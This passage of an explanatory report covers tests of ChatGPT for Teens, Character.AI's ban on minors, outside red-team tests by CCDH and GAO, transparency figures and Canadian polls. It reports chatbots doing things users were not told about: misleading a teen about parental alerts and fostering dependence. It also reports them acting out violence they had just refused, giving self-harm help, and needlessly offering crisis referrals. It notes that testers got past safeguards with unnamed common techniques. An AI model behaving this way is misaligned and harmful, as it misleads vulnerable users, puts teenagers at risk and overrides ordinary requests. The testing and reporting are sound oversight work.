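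ChatGPT also recommended crisis resources in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts called for a referral. A teenager who gets a crisis referral after asking about concentration may ignore a later one that they need.

In one conversation, a tester said they hadn't slept for four days and were hearing voices, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses they preferred. OpenAI should have learned from the GPT-4o update not to collect preferences from someone in that state.

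OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences in the before-and-after comparison. The group also didn't measure how often its testers agreed on their scores.

Other chatbots have similar problems. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

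### Estimating a user's age

These protections reach only users whom OpenAI believes to be teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The software considers how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, the topics they discuss and the age they gave.

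Under the policy in its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI is supposed to treat a user as a minor when the software isn't confident of the user's age. Adults put in the teen version by mistake can verify their age and ask to leave it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). An outside company checks their age.

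Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age estimates with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on topics such as middle-school homework, summer camp and getting lifts from their parents. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even though some testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies.

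A week may be too short for software that relies partly on users' long-term habits. But OpenAI's policy was to choose the teen version when in doubt, and a user who writes that she is 13 surely creates some doubt. The company could at least ask for proof of age after such a statement, although this would also inconvenience a novelist writing in a 13-year-old's voice.

Age-prediction software can also mistake many adults for minors, even at the 10% error rate from OpenAI's internal tests. Suppose a service has 100 million users, including 10 million minors, and its software misclassifies 10% of each group. It would miss 1 million minors and put 9 million minors and 9 million adults in the teen version, so half of the people in the teen version would be adults.

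### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's if the teenager agrees. Parents can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice, memory and image generation. Teenagers can end the link, but OpenAI then notifies their parents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

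By default, parents can't read their child's conversations. OpenAI may alert them in rare cases, when its software and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm, and promises to share only what parents or emergency services need. The alerts also cover violence and, since 10 September 2026, eating disorders.

For its main test of the alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account before any conversation began. The testers played four teenagers who were suicidal, harming themselves or struggling with an eating disorder. They described the problem explicitly from the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but none arrived at all.

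OpenAI disputes this result and told Common Sense Media that alerts work only after two accounts have been linked for about three hours. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company's claim that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media checked and found it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for more. It stands by its interpretation but doesn't say how many accounts there were of each kind. If only two or three had been linked for long enough, the test is weak evidence. The group could have resolved this by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the test.

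OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after reviewing the group's draft. Before then, a mother who linked the accounts on the evening she first feared for her son would have wrongly assumed that the alerts were on during the hours when she was most worried.

The group did receive four alerts during its longer tests, which ran for weeks. Two were for an account tested before the launch, and they arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two were for an account tested after the launch, and both arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics. A year earlier, Common Sense Media had found that alerts often took more than 24 hours, so they may be getting faster.

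Common Sense Media suspects that an alert depends on weeks of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis for the first time without her parents being alerted. But the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had presumably been linked for much longer, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences might explain the result.

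The alerts included the topic of the conversation but not its time, so a parent can't tell how recent the danger is. By comparison, the group found that some AI mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

In another test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though parental alerts were switched on for the account. This may be technically true, because a separate system sends the alerts, but a teenager is unlikely to draw that distinction. If her parents then got an alert, she would have good reason not to confide in ChatGPT again, and perhaps not in anyone else.

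### Whom OpenAI contacts

In August 2025 OpenAI was still not referring self-harm cases to the police. It gave suicidal users a helpline number, which they had to call themselves.

Within weeks, OpenAI made an exception for minors to its policy of not contacting anyone about self-harm. Altman said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*.

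For adults, OpenAI chose a milder approach. Users can name a trusted contact in advance, who has a week to accept the invitation. Before OpenAI's staff review a worrying conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to that person. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that OpenAI aims to finish the review in less than an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but sees none of the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

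Alerting a trusted contact is easier to defend than calling the police, because the user has chosen who will find out, and a friend at the door is less frightening than an officer. It also gives the user a chance to speak to the friend first. But it works only for people who set it up while they were well, and those at greatest risk may have nobody to name.

It could also require a lot of staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts or plans to ChatGPT. If one in a hundred of them had a trusted contact, and reviewers spent five minutes on each case, the work would occupy about 25 people full-time, or 1,250 if half of them had one. OpenAI would also need enough staff at night to meet its one-hour target.

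### Breaks and friendship

ChatGPT for Teens is also meant to keep young users from growing too attached to it. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 say that ChatGPT should not claim to be conscious, suggest that it has feelings for the user, or encourage emotional dependence. They also forbid sexual and violent role-play in the first person, even when it isn't graphic.

ChatGPT kept to some of these limits in Common Sense Media's tests. It refused all requests for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It was less reliable about violence. In one case it wrote that it wouldn't act out a scene with a gun, then acted it out in the next sentence.

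The group also sent 168 prompts about everyday teenage life from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies changed little after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it accepted their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested telling an adult when the problem was a stranger or an aggressive brother, but rarely when it was the user's attachment to ChatGPT.

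A friendly manner isn't always harmful, since a teenager might not mention suicide at all to an impersonal chatbot. But the tests probably understate how friendly ChatGPT can become, because the testers didn't change its personality settings. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can use those settings to make it warmer and more enthusiastic.

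Reminders to take a break should be easier to get right. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), a CNN story, reports that a reminder should appear when a teenager has been active for 90 minutes within three hours. Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat with more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the software may be timing each chat separately.

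The homework reminders worked as designed but achieved little. With the tutoring mode switched off, ChatGPT suggested it in 91% of the group's 80 tests but completed the whole assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had done so about 80% of the time.

### Character.AI's ban on minors

Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, tried similar protections and later gave up on them. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of emotional attachment to one of its chatbots, and his mother sued the company that October. In December the company introduced a separate model for minors, filters on what they wrote and read, a notice after an hour of continuous use, and clearer reminders that the characters weren't real.

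Less than a year later it announced that, from 25 November 2025, users under 18 could no longer talk to its chatbots or create new ones. They could still read their old conversations and make videos and images. In January 2026 the company and Google settled the mother's lawsuit and related cases on undisclosed terms.

If a company bans teenagers from chatting with its model, its software no longer has to recognise a crisis in their messages. But the company still has to know who is a teenager, and the person using an account isn't always its owner. Character.AI's chief executive, for example, said in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app through his account, under supervision. A ban may also be painful for lonely teenagers who suddenly lose a companion, and they might move to a service with fewer protections.

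Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT as well, until independent tests show that its protections work. The case for a ban is weaker than it was for Character.AI, whose main product was the relationship with a character, so little was left once the company removed the risk of attachment. Many teenagers use ChatGPT mainly for schoolwork, and a ban would take that away too. OpenAI could instead keep the tutoring and stop ChatGPT from acting like a friend, as its own rules already require.

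Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney. Forty attorneys general have asked that users' data be protected in the sale. That data presumably includes conversations that teenagers had before the ban.

### What simulated children can show

Common Sense Media mostly checked whether ChatGPT offered help when it should have. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group with branches in Britain and the United States, looks for harmful content. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the group's November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a supposed 13-year-old. OpenAI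 failed to alert parents in almost all cases.

Newsroom America doesn't report how many prompts the researchers used, how they defined a harmful reply or how OpenAI responded. The group's earlier study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), gives some idea of its approach. Researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with problems involving mental health, eating disorders and drugs, and prepared 20 prompts for each. They also sent the prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and classified 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful. Education Week (2025) reported that 47% of the harmful replies led to a follow-up message that encouraged more harmful behaviour. OpenAI said at the time that it was still refining ChatGPT's behaviour, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

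The 1,200 replies came through the developer interface, so the 53% figure may not reflect what a 13-year-old would have seen on ChatGPT's own site. The lower figure in 2026 does not prove that ChatGPT had improved, because the group may have used different prompts or accessed it in a different way.

Results can vary greatly with the prompts used. OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent both models 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and found that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies. Both findings could be correct, because a model might handle open despair better than its predecessor but be worse at spotting the danger in a calmly worded question.

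The two groups also disagree about the teen version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm, while Common Sense Media found that it generally didn't. Both report that parents rarely received alerts. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and, according to Consumer Reports, helped advise it on the parental controls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns against technology companies and says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. These interests might make Common Sense Media too gentle and the Center too harsh, so their agreement about alerts carries some weight. It carries less than it could because it is unclear whether both groups waited three hours after linking the accounts.

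Even a perfect test with simulated teenagers wouldn't show how often real teenagers receive harmful replies. If 41% of replies to a list of dangerous questions are harmful, the share across all teenagers' conversations could still be tiny. The test also wouldn't show whether teenagers would call the helpline, whether their parents would comfort or punish them after an alert, or whether an account with two years of ordinary homework on it would get the same treatment as a new one.

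Another weakness of the parental alert tests is that all the teenagers in the dedicated experiment were in danger. A system that alerted parents at any mention of suicide, even in a question about *Romeo and Juliet*, might have passed easily. A better test would include an equal number of teenagers who were only sad, curious or writing a story, and count the false alarms.

A simulated user is enough to show that a protection can fail. If OpenAI tells parents it will warn them about a crisis, one clear case where it fails to is worth investigating, even if such cases turn out to be rare.

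### Identity checks and privacy

Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers usually lose little. Suppose the novelist now writes about school life for young readers and works mostly in the late afternoon. The software might well take her for a 15-year-old and stop ChatGPT from acting out violent scenes with her. To regain access to those scenes, she would have to prove her age to an outside company, although she had done nothing unusual.

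A suicidal teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult could come to far more harm than an adult wrongly given the teen version. This justifies choosing the teen version when a user's age is in doubt, provided that adults can easily switch out of it. Checking everyone's identity isn't justified, because most adults and most teenagers would give up some privacy without being any safer. OpenAI could ask for proof only when the evidence of a user's age conflicts, as when a user registered as 19 writes that she is in middle school.

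Teenagers also have good reasons to keep some things from their parents. One of Common Sense Media's four characters was a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother was dead and who lived with her abusive father. The group treated the missing parental alert as a failure, but in a real case the alert would presumably have gone to the father and might have put her in more danger. A school counsellor who knew all this would probably call child protection services, but OpenAI's alerts go to whoever linked the account.

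The group wants the alerts to include the time of the conversation and more details about it. OpenAI should add the time, which is useful and reveals almost nothing. Details are riskier. If a boy writes that he wants to hurt himself because he is gay and fears his parents' reaction, his parents need to know about the danger but not the reason.

According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to train its models unless the teenager or a parent opts out. People hired to improve ChatGPT might therefore read conversations that a teenager's parents can't.

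Therapists who treat minors often explain at the first meeting what they would have to tell the parents. ChatGPT could do the same before a teenager confides anything, and it should never promise confidentiality on an account with parental alerts turned on.

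## Published figures and outside testing

OpenAI's transparency page has no figures on ChatGPT's parental alerts, so Common Sense Media had to use four fictional teenagers to test whether the alerts work. Most other parts of moderation are just as hard to check. For example, outsiders can learn how many accounts Anthropic closes, but not how many of the account holders had broken a rule.

### What the providers publish

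The table compares the main transparency pages of Anthropic and OpenAI for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's referral count comes from a separate post and covers the third quarter.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | Not published | Not published |
| Flags that staff reviewed | Not published | Not published |
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | Not published |
| Appeals | 398,000 | Not published |
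| Successful appeals | 42,000 | Not published |
| Reports of child sexual abuse | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Referrals to the police | Not published | More than 200 |
| Error rates | Not published | Not published |
| Response times | Not published | Not published |
| Number of reviewers | Not published | Not published |

Someone choosing between Claude and ChatGPT could compare them on only one of these figures, the number of child sexual abuse reports, which probably depends mostly on how many people use each service and upload images.

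When Anthropic launched its transparency hub in early 2025, it published figures on bans, appeals, successful appeals, child abuse reports and government requests for data, and called this choice "a starting point". The page still covers the same five subjects. Anthropic divides its child abuse reports into 12,614 from matched images, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 about grooming, trafficking and similar risks. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total it reports. The gap may have an ordinary explanation, but readers can't check it.

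Both companies report government requests more fully than their own decisions. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 299 non-emergency requests and disclosed data for 208 of them, or 70%. Anthropic received 22 and provided data for nine. OpenAI's count rose to 766 in the first half of 2026. The reports show how often each company discloses data when asked, but they don't cover referrals.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more detail. Maynard notes in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* that the reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow the EU's standard template in full, including precision and recall for automated detection. OpenAI says the Act also requires providers to describe their use of human moderators.

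It is unclear how much this reveals about private chats. Anthropic reports only on the parts of Claude's website that it believes the Act covers, and says that the template "is not always suitable" for such a service. The covered parts seem to include web search, because Anthropic mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search company. A precision figure for blocked links wouldn't show how often Anthropic mistakes a novelist's fiction for a threat.

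Comparable figures for Gemini or Grok are harder to find. Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini.

### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised a regular report on violence and other threats to community safety. According to Rijo, the first edition will cover July to December 2026, and others will follow every six months. The company plans to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to these problems, and how well its safeguards work. It also promises to include anonymised examples, changes to its policies and "relevant data".

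The examples could be the most valuable part. If OpenAI described one case that it referred to the police and one that fell just short of referral, readers would learn more about what the company means by "imminent" than from another definition.

But OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will include. Rijo points out that it didn't commit to breaking down referrals by country or giving error rates for age prediction. OpenAI promises "meaningful findings", which lets the company decide what is meaningful. (The post calls it a Community Safeguards Report at one point.) The first edition will cover a period that began more than a year after OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, so it may not show how many similar accounts the company handled under its old criteria.

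OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) presents case studies of how the company detects and prevents abuse. Other companies can learn what to look for from these examples, but relying on them is limiting because they can't include abuse that OpenAI missed.

### A minimum set of figures

In 2023 Gahntz suggested that providers might report how often and why they rejected users' prompts, and how often people complained about a model's replies. Three years later, neither figure appears on Anthropic's or OpenAI's main page. The following list adds figures that would have helped outsiders understand the failures since 2023.

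| Figure | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Flags by type of harm, and the share that a person read | Does anyone check the software? |
| Share of reviewed flags that were correct | How many harmless conversations do staff read? |
| Share of planted test cases that software and reviewers caught | How much harm do they miss? |
| Refusals of a fixed set of permitted requests, by language | Whom does the model wrongly refuse? |
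| Bans by reason, and the error rate in a random sample | How many innocent people lose their accounts? |
| Referrals by country, and recommendations that managers rejected | Do reviewers have real authority? |
| Time within which nine in ten flags, appeals and alerts were handled | Does help arrive soon enough? |
| Reviewers on duty, and the languages they read | Could they plausibly do the work? |

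A company should publish these figures together, because it can improve one by making another worse. Raising a classifier's threshold, for example, improves its precision but makes it miss more threats.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows why the count of rejected recommendations matters. The victims' families and OpenAI disagree about whether managers overruled the investigators, and the public may have to wait for a trial to find out. A routine count would show how often managers overrule their staff, though it wouldn't settle any single case.

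### Tests by people posing as users

Outsiders can open an account and test a service without the provider's permission. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four provided information that could help someone plan and carry out a serious attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

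The safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO's investigators got around them with common techniques. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) adds that one service locked GAO's account only after providing the information. A lock that late would do little to stop a real attacker unless the provider also called the police.

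The companies objected that GAO had no control group, so it couldn't show whether an investigator with a search engine would have found the same material. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how much danger the chatbots add. GAO accepts that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months, which a control group could have tested. The objection doesn't affect GAO's other finding, that the companies' safeguards failed to stop their models from giving this kind of help.

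The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. This may well be true, but only a repeat of the test could confirm it. Grok's provider pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company considers less risky and moderates under different rules, although an attacker can also buy a subscription.

GAO was right to keep its methods secret. It didn't say which chatbot produced which plan either, which also protects the companies, since none of them has to answer publicly for a particular failure.

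The safeguards failed in all four attempts, which shows that determined people can get past them, but not how often they do. Larger tests are better for comparing services. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in which researchers posed as teenagers. Eight helped them plan violence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

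Outsiders can also test how a company handles complaints. In September 2025 researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT. OpenAI answered one report within two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. That answer took seven days and didn't identify which report it was about. OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without replying, which this kind of test can't detect.

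### Audits with access to internal records

Someone with access to a provider's records could see what happened after a flag, including who read it and what they recommended. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has sought this kind of access since the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press reported on 30 October 2026 that the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February about its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions" its products had with the attacker. OpenAI didn't comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

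OpenAI may have good legal grounds for resisting the order. A court might find that it covers too much, or that some documents are confidential because of the lawsuits against the company. The investigation also concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour, so it may never establish who decided against calling the police. But a public authority with legal powers spent more than eight months asking about a case in which eight people died, and still had to go to court. A university researcher without those powers would have no chance of getting the documents.

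Regular audits might avoid some of this delay, because the company would know in advance what it had to hand over. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so it must undergo yearly independent audits and may be ordered to disclose data to regulators, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic calculated that in the six months to October 2025, Claude had far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users that trigger these duties.

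An auditor with access could also estimate missed harm much better than an outsider. In the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, the classifier with the low threshold misses only 50 threats, too few for a random sample of all conversations to find. But the auditor could sample the conversations most likely to contain missed threats. If 30 of the 50 were among the 20,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, a random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about 15. At five minutes per conversation, 20 people could read the sample in a little over a week. They would still miss the 20 threats with lower scores, and strangers would have read thousands of harmless conversations. A provider could reduce this intrusion by removing names and having its software discard obviously harmless conversations first.

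### Incident databases and researchers' access to data

An incident database collects reports of harm so that people can look for patterns. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), Sean McGregor describes the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation safety. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group reports about the same event.

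An incident database is a useful record of failures that reached the press. A developer planning a companion app for teenagers could read about earlier deaths and lawsuits in an afternoon. But the number of entries is a poor measure of how common a failure is, because journalists write about deaths and famous companies. The novelist's wrongful ban would probably never appear, and neither would an attack that a reviewer prevented.

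Aviation solved part of this problem by collecting reports from the people who see the mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has let American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses confidentially, with some protection from penalties. A similar system for chatbots could accept reports from safety reviewers. A reviewer who thought managers had wrongly rejected a referral could then report it to someone outside the company before anyone got hurt.

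Access to usage data could help researchers find harms that nobody reports. Some researchers have collected such data by asking users for it. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and collected a million of them. But people who know that researchers will publish their chats may avoid the subjects most relevant to unreported harms. The researchers also ran their own chatbot through OpenAI's developer interface, so the data can't show whom OpenAI banned or whose conversations its staff read.

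Providers have the real data and can let outside researchers study it without seeing it. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), economists at OpenAI and a Harvard researcher used software to classify more than a million conversations, so no person read the messages. The same method could measure how often ChatGPT gives a crisis helpline to people who need one. However, OpenAI chose the partner and had to approve the question, and a company is unlikely to volunteer for a study that might embarrass it.

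Gahntz noted that EU law already requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers. ChatGPT's designation should extend this duty to OpenAI. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear whether researchers could get data on conversations that involve no search.

### Public participation in the rules

Outside checks can show whether a provider follows its own rules, but they don't give users a say in what those rules are. Wisniak argues that companies should involve the people their systems affect or, where this isn't feasible, independent experts and civil society groups. She worries that most of the people who judge whether a model's replies are safe are well-off technical experts with Silicon Valley values.

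*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants, selected to be roughly representative, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements.

The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a set of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and improve its own replies. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's existing constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on each version. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found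 them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test.

The exercise showed that ordinary people can write workable rules for a model without making it less useful. It had little effect on Anthropic's product. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to adopt, and people outside the United States had no vote.

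The participants also discussed only how a chatbot should reply, not who should read conversations or when to call the police. The public may be better placed than a company to answer those last two questions. For example, someone has to decide how many needless police visits are acceptable to prevent one attack. Technical expertise can't settle that, and people could discuss it without seeing anyone's private chats. A provider could show a representative group several thresholds for calling the police, with estimates of the harm from needless visits and missed attacks under each, and promise in advance to adopt the group's choice or explain publicly why it wouldn't.

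### Objections to more openness

Providers have some good reasons not to publish everything. For example, small numbers can identify people. If OpenAI had reported a single referral from one Brazilian state, the farmer's neighbours could have guessed who it was. Reporting ranges or combining regions would mostly solve this.

Attackers could also exploit detailed figures. If a company revealed that it catches 90% of threats in English but only 40% in Zulu, an attacker might switch to Zulu. The company could give such a breakdown to auditors first and publish it after fixing the weakness, but with a deadline, since otherwise it might never fix it. Overall error rates are much safer to publish because they don't show how to avoid detection.

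Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A competitor might learn something from the design of a classifier, but hardly anything from the number of people who check its flags. Auditors could examine the design in confidence, as accountants do with a company's books. Small providers would have more trouble with the cost than OpenAI or Google, so regulators could reasonably ask less of them.

Critics mainly complain that providers currently evaluate themselves. A provider's internal oversight bodies may also be too weak. OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to oversee the company, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says early signs suggest that the nonprofit's oversight is inadequate and that it may lack the necessary staff and access. The campaign admits that it can't be sure, because much of the relevant information isn't public. If the nonprofit is doing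 its job well, OpenAI is losing credit for it by keeping the evidence private.

### Does disclosure raise trust?

Openness doesn't reliably increase trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested this with 103 students on an online course who marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh and lenient markers. Some students saw only their final mark, some also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and others saw the explanation and the original marks as well.

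Students who received roughly the mark they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they saw. Those who did worse than expected trusted it less if they saw only the mark, but an explanation restored their trust. Also showing them the original marks lowered it again, perhaps because they could then see how much their markers had disagreed. The study was small, and a disappointing mark is a minor loss compared with a closed account. But it suggests that a provider could gain trust by explaining a ban and lose some by showing how often its reviewers disagree.

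Experiments on government transparency are no more encouraging. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, gave people in the Netherlands and South Korea different amounts of information about official decisions. More information had little effect on trust, and sometimes reduced it.

However, higher trust may be the wrong goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should try to place trust well, in those who deserve it and not in others. If a provider discloses that it misses half of all serious threats and users then trust it less, the disclosure has worked. A parent who knows that alerts often fail might check on a child in person.

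Providers have little commercial reason to be the first to publish how many threats they miss. A company that did so would look worse than a competitor that had never counted, even if the competitor missed far more. Anthropic is already in this position because it publishes figures for its bans and successful appeals, while OpenAI publishes neither. The comparison would be fairer if every large provider had to publish the same figures for the same period and someone outside the companies checked them.

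## How users and the public respond to failures

Few people read transparency reports. Most hear about moderation when a shooting makes the news, or notice it when a chatbot they liked starts refusing their requests. Polls and usage figures record what people say and do after a failure, but they can't easily show that the failure caused the reaction. Experiments can show this, though they usually test a much milder failure than a real one.

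### Whom Canadians blame

Between 28 November and 7 December 2025, about two months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,454 Canadians about chatbots and young people. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), 56% held AI companies mainly responsible when young people come to harm, while 12% mainly blamed parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% the government. Most respondents (69%) supported stricter rules for how chatbots interact with young people, and 6% wanted looser ones.

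Respondents could support every safeguard without weighing one against another, so the Centre goes too far in calling the results an unambiguous democratic mandate. For example, 80% wanted limits on data collection and at least 74% wanted age verification, so at least 54% wanted both, even though checking ages usually means collecting more data. Only 46% liked the idea of separate chatbots for young people, and OpenAI launched something close to that the following August.

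A month after the shooting, the Angus Reid Institute, a nonprofit polling organisation, asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether companies like OpenAI should be legally required to report users. The question, printed in the institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), was about situations "like this", in which someone discusses "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics" with a chatbot.

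| Respondents | Yes, even if potentially illegal | Yes, if illegal | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 45% | 9% | 15% |
| Men 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Men 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
| Men 55 and over | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women 55 and over | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

The institute adds the first two columns and concludes that three-quarters want companies to report users who break the law. But it's hard to know what the larger group, the 45%, had in mind. Discussing an illegal topic isn't usually a crime, and neither is describing scenes of gun violence, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, so some of them may have picked a rule that wouldn't have covered the case they were thinking about. The question also doesn't mention violence, so a strict reading of "potentially illegal" would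 require OpenAI to report a teenager who asks how shoplifters avoid alarms.

Support for the broad duty to report was lowest among young men and highest among older women. Younger adults probably talk to chatbots more, so the duty may be least popular with the people whose conversations it would expose. Even so, 64% of men under 35 wanted some duty to report.

In a poll of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, 77% said chatbot companies should be required to report suspected imminent violence, 10% were opposed and 13% were unsure (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). Fewer than 1% "greatly" trusted tech giants and social media companies to protect their personal information. The Logic doesn't say how many subscribers answered, and people who pay for business news aren't typical Canadians, so the poll is poor evidence of national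 opinion.

Someone who doesn't trust OpenAI to judge well has a good reason to support a legal duty to report, because the law would take some of that judgement away from the company. One subscriber was "uneasy" about what the companies would count as an imminent threat. Support for such a law is therefore poor evidence that people accept a company's right to set its own threshold, and may well be evidence that they don't.

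### Did Tumbler Ridge change opinion?

In early May 2026 the polling firm Leger found that 69% of 1,848 Canadians supported keeping children under 16 off AI chatbots, according to Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*. The December survey, taken before the shooting, also found 69% support, but for stricter rules rather than a ban, so the two figures don't show whether the shooting changed support for a ban.

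The polls taken after the shooting also don't prove that it raised concern. Leger found that more than 80% of respondents worried about the effects of social media and chatbots on young people, but it didn't ask why. Its executive vice-president, Andrew Enns, suggested the shooting as one possible reason and American court verdicts against Meta and Google as another. Angus Reid's question about reporting users has no earlier version to compare with. It also reminded people of the shooting, so their answers may differ from what Canadians think when they don't have the case in mind.

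To measure the effect of the shooting, a pollster would need the same question from before and after it, as well as a comparison group. Suppose support for mandatory reporting had risen from 60% to 75% in Canada and from 55% to 63% in the United States over the same months. A simple estimate of the effect is the Canadian change minus the American one:

(75 − 60) − (63 − 55) = 7 percentage points.

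The other 8 points would reflect whatever moved opinion in both countries, such as the verdicts. These figures are invented. This estimate would probably be too low, because Americans also heard about Tumbler Ridge.

Sometimes an event happens halfway through a survey, and pollsters can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. An experiment is more reliable. A researcher could show a random half of the participants a news report about the case and ask everyone the same questions, though this would measure the effect of reading one article, not of living through months of coverage.

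### Surveys in the United States and elsewhere

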